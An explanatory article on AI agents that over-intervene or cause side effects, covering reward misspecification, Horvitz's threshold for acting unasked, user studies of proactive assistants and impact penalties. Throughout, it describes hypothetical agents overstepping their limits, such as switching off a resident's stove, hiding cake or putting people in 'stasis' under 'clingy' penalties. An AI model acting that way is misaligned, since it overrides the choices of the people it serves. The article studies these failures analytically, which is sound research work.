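# Over-intervention and side effects in AI agents that act in human affairs

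## What it means for an agent to intervene too much

An AI agent is a program that observes some part of the world and acts on it in pursuit of an objective. It over-intervenes when it acts in people's affairs beyond what they asked for or would accept. This includes stopping people from acting as well as acting uninvited on their behalf. A related problem is the side effect, a change the agent causes that its task did not require and its objective does not mention. Designers of office software ran into over-intervention in the 1990s, with assistants that interrupted users. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards, took up side effects as a formal problem around 2016. Both problems became more pressing once companies let language models send messages, change files and operate machines.

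The problem is easy to see in a home. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a house in which a language model that can also read images controls a wheeled robot, the stove, the locks and the water main. Some episodes open with a smoke alarm in the kitchen. The cause may be a pan of oil close to igniting, a pan already on fire, a resident frying dinner or a broken sensor. The alert gives only its type, its time and the device that sent it, and the agent has to decide how to respond.

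### Rewards and what they leave out

The standard mathematical description of such an agent is the Markov decision process. Its *state*, s, is everything relevant about the house at one moment, including whether the burner is lit, how hot the pan is and where the resident is standing. (A real agent sees only part of this, through cameras and other sensors, but the simpler picture is enough for now.) An *action*, a, is something the agent can do at that moment, such as taking a camera image, switching off the burner or waiting. The *transition function*, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the next state will be s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. A *policy*, π(a | s), is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward*, r(s, a), is a number the agent receives at each step, chosen by the designer to express the task.

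The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The agent chooses its policy only by this sum of discounted rewards. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent that must get from A to B as quickly as possible, with a vase standing on the shortest path. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 on arrival and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the direct route takes four steps, it is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the route around the vase takes six, it is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Breaking the vase changes neither value, so the agent takes the direct route through it. Raising γ to 0.999 shrinks the difference to about 0.002, but the agent still breaks the vase because it picks the higher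 value however small the difference.

A penalty for breaking the vase would address only one kind of damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot moving a box could disrupt a room in many other ways, such as shorting out a socket or gouging the wall. A designer may not be able to think of every such disruption in advance. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment leaves the agent indifferent to the rest, so it may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain on its task.

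Under some conditions, leaving something out of an agent's objective gives the agent a reason to reduce it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the state as a list of attributes, all of which a person values, and gives the agent an objective that mentions only some of them. The attributes compete, as they would for a fixed budget, and each has a minimum value. The paper's first theorem is that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute in that state is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

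The paper's example is a content feed in which people value four things, namely advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose each value starts at 5, for a total of 20, and none can go below zero. An agent that maximises only revenue and engagement quality pushes both to about 7.1 and the other two to zero. Its own score rises from 10 to about 14.1, while the total that people care about falls from 20 to about 14.1.

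The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that everything competes with everything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also grant that the final state need not be a bad one. It is certain to be bad only if, roughly, gains elsewhere cannot keep making up for the loss of the neglected attribute and that attribute's floor is low enough. Many things in a house do not compete with a robot's errands. A robot that fetches somebody's glasses has no use for the family photographs and will normally leave them where they are. But its objective gives it no reason to leave them there, and if the photographs are ever between it and the glasses, the robot will treat them the same way as the vase.

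### Side effects and intended effects

An agent has to change things to be useful, so change alone can't be what is wrong with an agent breaking a vase on its way to point B. Krakovna and colleagues compare this agent with one whose task is to make an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs. The broken vase and the broken eggs are equally irreversible, but the first agent could have reached B without breaking the vase by taking a little more time. The broken vase is therefore a side effect, while the broken eggs are an intended effect.

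This also explains why a simple prohibition works badly. A rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would prevent it from breaking the vase, but it would also prevent it from making an omelette, however much the cook wanted one. The difference between the two cases is a matter of degree, since most people would be less sure that breaking the vase was unnecessary if going around it took a day. Krakovna and colleagues therefore weigh disruption against the gain from an action, with a penalty that should be larger than the small gain from a shortcut but smaller than the large gain from a finished omelette.

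A side effect need not be harmful, either. Amodei and colleagues argue that an agent need not avoid a side effect everyone likes, only damage to other people's interests. They do expect side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of a place may already reflect what people want, so a disturbance is more likely to make it worse than better. That argument is plausible for a tidy living room but weaker for a room its owner was about to repaint. Whether a change matters depends on what somebody wanted and was about to do.

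### Two forms of over-intervention

One form of over-intervention is stopping a person from doing something, as when a smoke alarm sounds while a resident is frying dinner and the agent switches off the stove. ElMallah and colleagues express this fault as a formal check on the whole episode, which requires the stove to stay on at every step when a resident is cooking. If the agent turns it off, the episode counts as failed, even if the agent relights the burner a moment later.

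Suppose instead that the sensor is broken and the agent calls the emergency services. The agent has done something for the residents that they did not ask for, though it has not stopped anyone's activity. The residents now have to explain the situation to the firefighters at their door. The corresponding check is that the agent does not send a message to the emergency services at any step.

The distinction matters because the agent has different evidence in the two cases. Someone standing at the stove with a pan shows by their actions what they want to happen next. With the unrequested call, the residents may have done nothing to show what they want, so the agent has to ask them or estimate what they would accept.

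No list of forbidden actions would prevent either form, because an action that is excessive in one situation can be correct in another. In the same simulated kitchen, the agent should switch off the stove if a pan is overheating and call the emergency services if the pan is on fire. Both forms can also occur at once. In one task, a leak sensor is wet because a watering can has tipped over. An agent that closes the water main acts uninvited and also cuts off water to every tap in the house.

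Over-intervention and side effects overlap but are not the same. An agent rewarded only for keeping pans from burning does best by switching off the stove at every alarm. The ruined dinner is a side effect in the strict sense, since the objective does not mention dinner. An agent rewarded for its owner's healthy diet might throw out the frying pan. The objective favours this change, so it is not a side effect, but the owner has the same grounds for complaint. Current systems tend to intervene too much. Across six models, ElMallah and colleagues counted 42 failed episodes with a forbidden intervention and 16 with a missed one, although one model showed the opposite pattern.

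### Two models of a person

The Markov decision process described so far has one decision-maker, the agent. The designer must also represent the resident in the model, and can do so in two ways.

Write a_H for the resident's action and π_H(a_H | s) for the probability that they take it in state s. What happens next in the kitchen depends on both parties, so the full transition function is P(s′ | s, a, a_H). A designer who knows π_H, or has a good estimate of it, can average the resident out:

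P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_H(a_H | s) · P(s′ | s, a, a_H), summed over the resident's actions a_H

The left-hand side is an ordinary transition function for a single agent, in which the resident is one more process in the house, like the cooling of the pan. Under this model of the *person as object*, the agent predicts a person's behaviour and might also block or steer it.

Suppose the resident leaves the kitchen to answer the telephone with the burner lit. Nine times out of ten they come back in time and turn it down. One time in ten they forget, and then the pan burns with probability 0.5. If the agent waits, the averaged model gives a burnt pan with probability 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A stove with a thermostat that sticks one time in twenty, and burns the pan whenever it does, would produce the same 0.05, so we can't tell from the average whether the cause is a forgetful cook or a faulty part.

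People who train agents for cooperation routinely treat the other agents as part of the environment's dynamics. *Optimal Behavior Prior*, a 2022 paper on learning models of human partners, describes them this way and gives the reason: once the other party's policy is known, a problem with two decision-makers reduces to a problem with one, which standard algorithms can handle. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sum, with an added variable for each partner's style and skill, to train agents for a cooperative cooking video game. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) averages a second time, over a population of possible partners. This practice is neither a mistake nor a slight to anyone, and Liang and colleagues' method improved play with real human teammates.

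The designer can instead skip the sum and keep a_H in the model. The result is a *stochastic game*, which *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning* defines as a generalisation of the Markov decision process to several agents. Each player has a set of available actions, all players choose at the same time, and the next state and the rewards depend on their joint choice. This model treats the *person as chooser*. The resident has options and a policy of their own, and the model can represent their decisions as their own.

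Both models may predict the resident equally well. Given the same π_H, they assign the same probability to a burnt pan, because one is the average of the other. The game has no advantage when people change their habits, either. If the resident learns that the agent always minds the stove and stops hurrying back, the old π_H is out of date in both models. The formalism also does not fix which party is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function from the history of an interaction to probabilities over actions, and an environment as a function from that history to probabilities over observations. Swapping actions and observations therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

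The models differ in how they attribute outcomes. Suppose the agent waited, the resident forgot and the pan burned. In the averaged model, the agent waited and a one-in-twenty event followed, so a designer can attribute the burned pan only to the agent. The game represents the resident's action separately. Alexander Turner built on this difference in his 2018 essay *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, which traced the tendency of some agents to restrain people partly to a failure to model people as more than "objects in the world". He granted that there may be no fundamental choosers who escape determinism, but proposed game-theoretic agency as a useful abstraction for protecting human autonomy. In a comment on the essay, Victoria Krakovna suggested extending the human's place in his scheme to any process that can react to the agent, human or not. Her suggestion shows that the designer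 has to decide who or what counts as a player, since accurate prediction alone doesn't settle the question.

The two models also differ in what the agent may alter. Suppose the agent can lock the burner. In the averaged model, locking it lowers the risk from 0.05 to zero and is no different from repairing a thermostat. In the game, locking it removes one of the resident's available actions, and the designer can forbid or penalize that. The designer has to add such a rule, because games do not inherently prevent players from removing each other's options. Chess players, for example, do so regularly.

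Researchers have tried two broad remedies. The first limits change by subtracting an *impact penalty* from the agent's reward. The penalty grows with how much the world has changed, so the designer doesn't have to list everything the agent shouldn't break, such as a vase. In its crudest form, as Amodei and colleagues warned, the penalty also leads the agent to resist changes that other people make, a fault that later work calls interference. The second remedy treats people's choices as their own, either by holding the agent responsible only for its part in an outcome or by using what people choose as evidence of what the agent should help them do.

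## When an assistant should act unasked (from 1998)

The assistants in 1990s office software over-intervened mildly, by offering help nobody had asked for. Researchers who studied the problem proposed that a program should estimate how likely the person is to want help, and act only if that probability is high enough to justify the risk of being wrong.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft Research started the Lumière project in 1993 to infer what software users were trying to do and what help they needed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early study in which human experts took the place of the software. The experts watched volunteers use Excel on a monitor in a separate room and typed advice, which the volunteers thought came from an experimental help system.

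The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and bad advice did harm. Volunteers took it seriously and started trying whatever feature it described. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed right, and gave more advice of the same kind. With practice they learned to give less advice and to phrase it conditionally, beginning with "if you are trying to do x".

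The Excel prototype replaced the experts with a Bayesian network, a model that works back from observations to the probabilities of their possible causes. The observations included searching through several menus, undoing a command and pausing after a burst of activity. The program used these, along with the user's skill level and any question the user typed, to compute probabilities for about 40 problems the user might have. It also computed the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment, which is useful because a person can be stuck and still not want help.

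A small window opened with advice when the probability that help was welcome passed a threshold. Users could move the threshold with a slider. In *Lumiere Project*, his own account of the work, Horvitz calls the slider a "volume control" for interruptions. The window did not interrupt typing, and it closed with a brief apology if the user ignored it.

In January 1997 Microsoft released the Office Assistant, an animated character best known in its paperclip form, Clippy. It could recognise thousands of possible goals in each Office program, but it used much less evidence than the prototype. It kept no record of the user's skill and looked only at the most recent actions. Once the user typed a question, it ignored those too. Microsoft also left out the calculation of whether to interrupt. The Bayesian part of the Office Assistant worked only when the user asked for help. The Office team had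 added a fairly simple set of rules that made the character appear with unrequested tips.

Many users disliked the character, and Microsoft eventually discontinued it. Horvitz writes that his team had worried the tips would be distracting and hoped that later versions would use the team's probability threshold and windows that nobody had to dismiss. He was defending a design that Microsoft had passed over, and he gives no measurements of what annoyed people. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the failure of early assistants to their reliance on preset messages or simple models, which left them unable to do what users expected. Both explanations may be right, since a poor guess is more annoying when the user has to stop work to dismiss it. Lack of testing doesn't explain the failure, since by Horvitz's count more than 25,000 hours of usability studies went into Office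 97.

### The threshold for acting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a general rule for deciding when to act. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the program can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, an add-on for the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from its text how likely the user was to want an appointment. It could then open the calendar and fill in the details.

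Let G mean that the user has the goal in question, and let p be the probability of G given the evidence. The agent can act (A) or not act (¬A), and the user either has the goal or doesn't, which gives four outcomes. Each has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user:

| | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | u(A, G) | u(A, ¬G) |
| Agent does not act | u(¬A, G) | u(¬A, ¬G) |

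The expected utility of each option is the average of its row, weighted by probability:

EU(act) = p · u(A, G) + (1 − p) · u(A, ¬G)

EU(wait) = p · u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A, ¬G)

Acting is better when the first value is larger. Collecting the terms in p on one side and those in 1 − p on the other gives the condition

p · [u(A, G) − u(¬A, G)] > (1 − p) · [u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of wanted help compared with waiting, which we can call b. The bracket on the right is the cost of unwanted help compared with waiting, c. If both are positive, the condition becomes p > p\*, where

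p\* = c / (b + c)

Suppose wanted help benefits the user by 4 and unwanted help harms the user by 6. The threshold is then 6 / (4 + 6) = 0.6. If LookOut is 70% sure that the user wants an appointment, the expected value of acting is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, compared with 0 for waiting, so it should act. If it is 50% sure, the expected value of acting is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so it should wait. The units don't matter, because doubling both numbers leaves the threshold at 0.6.

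The threshold changes with the situation. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is worse for someone who is concentrating on something else. If that raises the harm of unwanted help from 6 to 12, the threshold rises to 12/16, or 0.75. A user in a hurry loses more when wanted help doesn't come. If the benefit of help rises from 4 to 9 while the harm stays at 6, the threshold falls to 6/15, or 0.4. Researchers have since applied the same kind of threshold to decide when a language model should use an external tool.

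### Asking first

The agent can also ask the user. Horvitz gives this option two utilities, one for a user who has the goal and one for a user who doesn't. Asking is usually better than providing an unwanted service and usually a little worse than providing a wanted one.

In the simplest version, the user loses q by being asked, whatever the answer, and the agent then does as the user says. Asking is worth p · b − q more than waiting, so it is better than waiting when p is above q/b. It is better than acting without asking when the expected loss from a wrong guess, (1 − p) · c, is more than q, or equivalently when p is below 1 − q/c. If the benefit is 4, the loss from a wrong guess is 6 and the loss from asking is 1, the agent should wait below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and about 0.83, and act without asking above that. At 70% certainty, the agent should therefore ask first, although it would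 have acted if it couldn't ask.

These numbers assume a small penalty for asking a question. If the penalty is 2.4 or more, there is no range in which asking is best, and the agent is back to a single threshold of 0.6. The penalty can easily get that high if the question breaks someone's concentration or comes up ten times a day.

Horvitz therefore designed LookOut to limit how much its questions disturbed users. A user could answer aloud, and if the user ignored the question, the character apologised and disappeared. LookOut also delayed its offers, because users wanted time to read a message before dealing with the calendar, and more time if the message was long. When it could not identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. This was less help than a full appointment, but it left the user less to undo if the guess was wrong.

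### What happens when people use such assistants

Language models have revived interest in unrequested help, particularly for programmers, because a model can read the code a person is working on. Chen and colleagues gave 65 students programming tasks in a web-based editor. Each student spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three assistants that also made suggestions unasked. The standard version offered up to three suggestions when the student paused, with at least 20 seconds between rounds. A second version could also preview a suggested change in the student's code. A third waited only 5 seconds between rounds, offered up to five suggestions at a time and left out some of the instructions that guided the model.

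| Version in Chen and colleagues' study | Increase in test cases passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

All three versions significantly improved the students' test results, but fewer than half of the students liked the version that interrupted most. An agent that maximised only test results would have no reason to replace that version with ordinary chat.

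The study does not show how much of the improvement came from taking the initiative, because the ordinary chat assistant could not see the student's code. One student called it "pretty useless" for that reason. A fairer comparison would have given both assistants the code. The drop in preference is hard to attribute to frequency alone, because the third version also changed the number of suggestions and the model's instructions.

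*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) compared three assistants that used the same language model and the same basic instructions. Eighteen computer science students completed a short Python project with each. The first assistant only answered requests. The second also sent messages and edited code on its own initiative, without showing where it was working. The third did the same but had a visible cursor in the editor, a short label describing what it was doing, and conversations attached to particular lines of code.

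Students needed about 35 seconds to take in each response from the assistant that waited for requests, and about 19 or 20 seconds with either of the others, but the time to finish a project did not differ significantly between the three. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated disruption at 1.56 for the assistant that waited, 4.61 for the hidden one and 3.78 for the visible one. Pu and colleagues conclude that visibility eased disruption. Students' comments support this, but the difference between 4.61 and 3.78 was not statistically significant, and with 18 participants it could easily be chance. The evidence that unrequested help was disruptive is much stronger.

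Timing also mattered. The two assistants with initiative intervened 398 times. Students used 53% of these interventions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They responded well when the assistant stepped in after they had run the program or pasted in a block of code. Pauses were a poor cue. Pu and colleagues had treated 30 seconds without activity as a sign of low mental workload, but students said they were often thinking hard at those moments and wanted to try a problem themselves before getting help. Lumière had also used pauses as evidence that someone needed assistance.

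*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day field study in which 15 professional developers used an assistant that offered code-quality suggestions during their normal work. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that appeared after a commit, when a developer records a finished piece of work. They dismissed 62% of mid-task suggestions, such as those that appeared after they declined an AI edit. Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, which is plausible, but developers who have just turned down an AI's edit may not want more help from it.

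Engagement is also a doubtful measure of whether help was welcome. The volunteers in the Lumière study engaged with bad advice too, and it led them further from what they were trying to do. A system that learned from clicks could make the same mistake as the experts in the other room. (Learning a person's goal from behaviour is a larger subject, with its own methods.)

The 2026 studies suggest that people can feel in control even when an assistant acts unasked, provided they have decided how it does so. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compared help at the press of a button with help on a timer, and participants reported similar levels of control in both conditions. Those with the timer had settings much like Lumière's slider, which let them choose how often the AI stepped in and how many steps it took, and they said they liked having this choice.

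Ratings of a whole session can hide the moments when an assistant gets in the way. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), 13 of 16 participants rated an assistant called SpotMe 5 or higher out of 7 for intervening at appropriate moments. But in interviews, participants described some of its help as premature and some as too late, depending on how far their own thinking had got, even though their goal may have stayed the same throughout.

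### What the utilities leave out

Horvitz's rule works well only if its inputs are accurate. Suppose a designer sets the harm of unwanted help at 6 when it is really 12. At a probability of 0.65, the agent calculates that acting is worth 0.5 more than waiting, so it acts, and the user ends up 1.6 worse off on average than if it had waited. Overestimating p causes the same kind of error. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves, but the system came with default values.

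A designer can estimate annoyance from dismissals and complaints, but it is harder to measure harm to a person's interest in deciding for themselves, which can suffer even when the agent guesses correctly. In Pu and colleagues' study, one student felt less ownership of the code as the assistant took more initiative, and another described "fighting against the AI" over how to plan the work. The students raised these objections in interviews. The questionnaire also covered control, but responses differed significantly only on disruption, awareness of what the AI was doing, and whether it felt more like a tool or a partner.

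The designer can include this interest in the rule. Suppose a person loses an amount d whenever the agent acts without being asked, whether or not they wanted the result. In the earlier example, the benefit of wanted help falls to 4 − d and the cost of unwanted help rises to 6 + d. Their sum is still 10, so the threshold becomes (6 + d)/10. If d is 1, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.7. If d is 4, it reaches 1, and the agent should never act unasked, however certain it is of what the person wants. Better prediction reduces the number of wrong guesses but not d. A designer who omits d models the person as an object and counts only wrong predictions as mistakes.

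Asking leaves the decision with the person, but the question itself can be threatening. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) ran two experiments, with 761 and 571 participants, in which people imagined themselves in a work situation they had read about. Unrequested help from an AI threatened people's sense of being competent and independent more than help they had asked for, and made them less willing to accept it. Harari and Amir expected an offer of help to be less threatening than help given without asking, but found no significant difference. People may react differently to a real assistant than to a description of one. Still, a designer who bases q only on the seconds it takes to answer a question is probably setting it too low.

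Letting people choose their own threshold helps, because they can consider drawbacks the designer missed. But a single threshold applies to every kind of help, and someone may be glad to let the assistant schedule all their appointments but still want to write their own letters.

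## Penalties on change that lead an agent to restrain people (2016 to 2018)

Setting Horvitz's threshold requires a designer to estimate the benefit and drawback of each kind of help. This is possible for opening a calendar, but a robot that moves around a house can affect hundreds of things its designer never thought about. From about 2016, researchers in reinforcement learning tried to get around this problem by penalizing the agent for change of any kind.

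### The case for a general penalty

The simplest impact penalty measures how far the world has moved from where it started:

total = task reward − λ · d(s, s₀)

Here s₀ is the agent's starting state, s is the present state, d is some measure of the distance between them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on that distance. The state used for comparison, in this case s₀, is called the *baseline*.

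In the earlier vase example, the detour is worth about 0.13 less than the direct route, so the agent takes the detour if breaking the vase adds a penalty larger than that.

Amodei and colleagues thought a general penalty was worth trying because side effects are more alike than tasks are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over the furniture. A designer might therefore train a penalty on many tasks and reuse it on a new one.

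*Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, makes the more ambitious argument that "change as little as possible" might be a much simpler idea for an agent to learn than a list of bad changes. Any such list depends on human values, which are complicated, and would go out of date as soon as the agent gained an ability that nobody had considered. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna called this kind of research "minimalistic value alignment" because it tries to capture some of what people don't want without specifying everything they do want.

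Nobody had a precise version of the simple idea, however, and Naiff and Goel still described a formal definition as elusive in their 2023 review of the field, *Low-impact agency*. Part of the difficulty is that the distance between two states depends on how the designer describes them. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which constantly changes the state if the description includes the position of the blades, but not if it includes only whether the fan is on.

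A penalty on distance from the starting state makes the agent resist other people's changes too, so Amodei and colleagues suggested using a different baseline: how the world would have turned out if the agent had been passive, such as by standing still. The agent is then not penalized for changes that would have happened anyway. But standing still can also do damage, as when a robot stops halfway through carrying a heavy box, so they also suggested using a policy already known to be safe as the baseline.

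### Comparing with a world in which the AI stayed off

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, chose a baseline in which the AI never starts running. Armstrong had sketched the idea earlier in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post asking readers for suitable mathematical tools. The two philosophers were worried about very powerful systems, for which even a modest goal could be dangerous. An AI told to filter spam from one account could succeed by shutting down the internet. They proposed giving such an AI the objective

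U = u − μR

where u is its score on the task, R is the size of its impact and μ is the weight on impact. The score u has an upper limit and R has none, so the AI cannot make up for an enormous impact by doing enormously well at its task.

To define R, they imagine that the signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI can then compare a forecast of the future given X with one given ¬X. The gas is needed because a forecast given ¬X makes sense only if ¬X has some chance of happening.

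The forecasts cannot cover every atom, since any action at all moves some atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe the world by a very long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. These need not matter to anyone. The list only has to be so long and varied that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing something on it. They think this would take millions of variables, if not billions. If V stands for one combination of values for all of them, one possible measure of impact is

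R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

which is the largest difference between the two forecasts for any combination V.

Because R compares probabilities, it does not count effects that the AI could not foresee. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly because of this, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed who governs, but the AI could not have predicted this, so its impact should count as low.

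The paper contains no experiments, but it describes what could go wrong. The obvious way to set μ is to start so high that the AI does nothing and then lower it gradually. A million reductions might have no effect and the next might produce dangerous behaviour, with no useful setting in between. There may be no safe setting at all, because people will notice, report and discuss anything useful the AI does, and the discussion could influence economic policy or the later development of AI. All of this would count towards R.

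Armstrong and Levinstein therefore looked for ways to allow chosen effects. In one, a laser has to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical, and each considers only cases in which the other is off. The laser misses in those cases, so each AI can give the right coordinate and still count as having little impact. The method fails if the AIs can see each other, which makes it hard to use for robots in a shared house.

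### Turner's whitelist

Alexander Turner tried a measure that a program could compute from what it sees. Writing in June 2018 as TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase*, he proposed *whitelisting*, in which the designer approves a few kinds of change and the agent pays a penalty for all others. It works as follows:

1. The agent divides what it sees into objects and gives each object a probability of belonging to each class. It might be 90% sure that something is a vase and 10% sure that it is a heap of shards.
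2. Before the agent starts work, the designer shows it examples of acceptable changes, such as videos. The agent records each change from one class to another on the whitelist. Direction matters, so approval for turning a dirty plate into a clean one does not cover the reverse.
3. While working, the agent compares its probabilities at each moment with those a moment earlier. If probability has moved between classes in a way that is not on the whitelist, the agent pays in proportion to the amount that moved.

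Suppose the vase falls over and the agent goes from 10% to 90% sure that it is looking at shards. A probability of 0.8 has moved from "vase" to "shards". If the penalty for a complete change is 5, the agent receives a penalty of 4.

Turner also described a version without fixed classes. The agent represents each object as a point in a space where similar objects should lie close together, and the penalty for a change grows with its distance from the nearest approved change. The designer would then not have to approve every small variation separately.

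Turner tested the version with classes in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of up to five squares by five, where agents earned reward for reaching a goal quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects. The whitelisting agent broke almost none, although his charts show that it failed up to 10 levels as simulated errors in recognising objects increased.

These are good results, but they cannot show how the agent would treat people, because the task only involved getting past objects. A 2017 DeepMind test had the same limitation, since the agent was alone with a box that blocked its way. It had to push the box either into a corner, where the box would be stuck, or to the side, from where the agent could push it back.

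The problem with people comes from the third step of whitelisting, in which the agent compares its beliefs before and after a change without accounting for who caused it. If a resident knocks over the vase, the agent receives the same penalty as if it had done so itself, so it has a reason to stop the resident as well as to avoid knocking the vase over.

Turner pointed this out in the same post. He called an agent "clingy" if it stops both itself and other people from having certain effects. He warned that the easiest way for it to avoid penalties might be to put objects into some kind of protected stasis and then do the task.

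In the comments on Turner's post, Abram Demski called clinginess the most damning problem with whitelisting. He argued that a safeguard should not make a well-behaved AI behave badly, but whitelisting would lead such an AI to reduce the impact of everything in the universe. In a reply to another commenter, Turner described an agent that cures cancer. The agent would be penalized for the things the cured people went on to break, so he expected it to cure them and then put them in stasis.

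### The slice of cake

For example, a robot might earn 10 points for vacuuming the hall and lose 5 for each irreversible change from the starting state, whoever makes the change. A slice of cake is on the kitchen table, and a resident will eat it with probability 0.9. The robot can first move the cake to a high cupboard, a reversible action with a penalty of 1 point.

| | Robot pays for every irreversible change | Robot pays only for changes it causes |
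|---|---|---|
| Leave the cake | 10 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 | 10 |
| Move the cake | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

In the middle column, the robot moves the cake. The cake has nothing to do with vacuuming, and the robot earns its 10 either way. It interferes only because of the penalty, which the designer added for safety.

More generally, if the resident eats the cake with probability p, the robot's expected penalty is 5p for leaving the cake and 1 for moving it. The robot therefore moves the cake when p is above 0.2 and leaves it on the table when p is lower, as it might be for a resident who dislikes cake. Under Horvitz's rule, a higher probability that someone wants something is a reason to help them get it, whereas here it is a reason to stop them.

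The penalty that keeps the robot from breaking the vase also gives it a reason to hide the cake. A smaller penalty would remove that reason. If the penalty for an irreversible change were 1.1 instead of 5, leaving the cake would be worth 10 − 0.9 × 1.1, or about 9.01, and the robot would leave it alone. But the robot would then also break a vase for any shortcut worth more than 1.1.

With whitelisting, the designer could approve the change from cake to crumbs. The robot would still interfere with anything residents did that the designer had not approved, so the designer would have to list ordinary human activities. Turner had argued that gaps in a whitelist lead to missed opportunities but not to unsafe behaviour. That is reasonable for an agent on its own, but in a house with people, a gap gives the agent a reason to restrain them.

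Whitelisting also puts little or no penalty on restraint. A slice of cake in a high cupboard is still a slice of cake, so the agent incurs no penalty for moving it there. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, a 2019 essay by Turner, lists cases that a measure based on the identity of objects would misjudge, including losing your keys and being locked in a room. A locked door is still a door and the person behind it is still a person, so the agent would incur no penalty for locking someone in, but the full penalty for whatever that person might have broken outside.

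These calculations assume an agent that works out the total for each action and chooses the action with the highest. Turner later added a note to the whitelisting post, in which he rejected the idea that rewards specify an AI's goals and argued that they shape what it learns to do. A robot trained with this penalty might never learn to hide cakes, especially if nobody ate any during its training. The example shows what behaviour the penalty favours, which matters most for an agent that plans well.

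### Prediction and attribution

Turner argues that agents are clingy partly because they model people only as objects. The cake example shows that understanding people better would not stop such an agent from interfering.

Suppose the robot can predict perfectly, each morning, whether the resident would eat the cake that day if it were left out. On nine days out of ten they would, so the robot moves the cake, because moving it is worth 9 and leaving it is worth 5. On the tenth day they wouldn't, so the robot leaves the cake and earns 10. The robot's average rises from 9 to 9.1, but the resident now has access to the cake only on days when they don't want it.

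Turner's essay on clinginess assumes an agent that predicts people and consequences perfectly, and clinginess is still a problem for it. He suspected that knowledge makes the problem worse. People don't hold themselves responsible for some results of their actions because they could not foresee them. If we knew every consequence in advance and still took an action that ended in a forest fire, he asked, "whom could we blame but ourselves?" An agent with perfect foresight has no such excuse for anything it could have prevented, including other people's actions.

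The fault therefore lies in attributing the resident's actions to the robot. Both columns of the table use the same forecast of 0.9, and the robot behaves differently in the right-hand column only because the penalty there leaves out what the resident does. Krakovna and colleagues made it a general requirement that a penalty should apply to the agent's effects and not to those of the environment, and Turner quotes this requirement in an essay from September 2018.

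An agent can meet this requirement in the cake example without treating the resident as a chooser. Suppose the robot uses Armstrong and Levinstein's formula with μ = 5, and R measures only the change in the probability that somebody eats the cake. With the robot off, that probability is 0.9. If the robot leaves the cake, the probability is still 0.9, so R is 0 and the robot gets 10. If it moves the cake, the probability falls to 0, so R is 0.9 and the robot gets 10 − 1 − 4.5 = 4.5. The robot therefore leaves the cake, and it would do the same if the cake-eater were a dog. A better baseline is enough in this example, so Turner was right to present his diagnosis as only part of the explanation.

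The baseline is no longer enough when people respond to what the agent does. Suppose the robot's task is to bring the resident tea, and having tea raises the probability that the resident eats the cake from 0.2 to 0.9. If the robot leaves the cake, R is 0.7 and the robot gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. If it moves the cake, R is only 0.2 and the robot gets 10 − 1 − 1 = 8, so it brings the tea and hides the cake.

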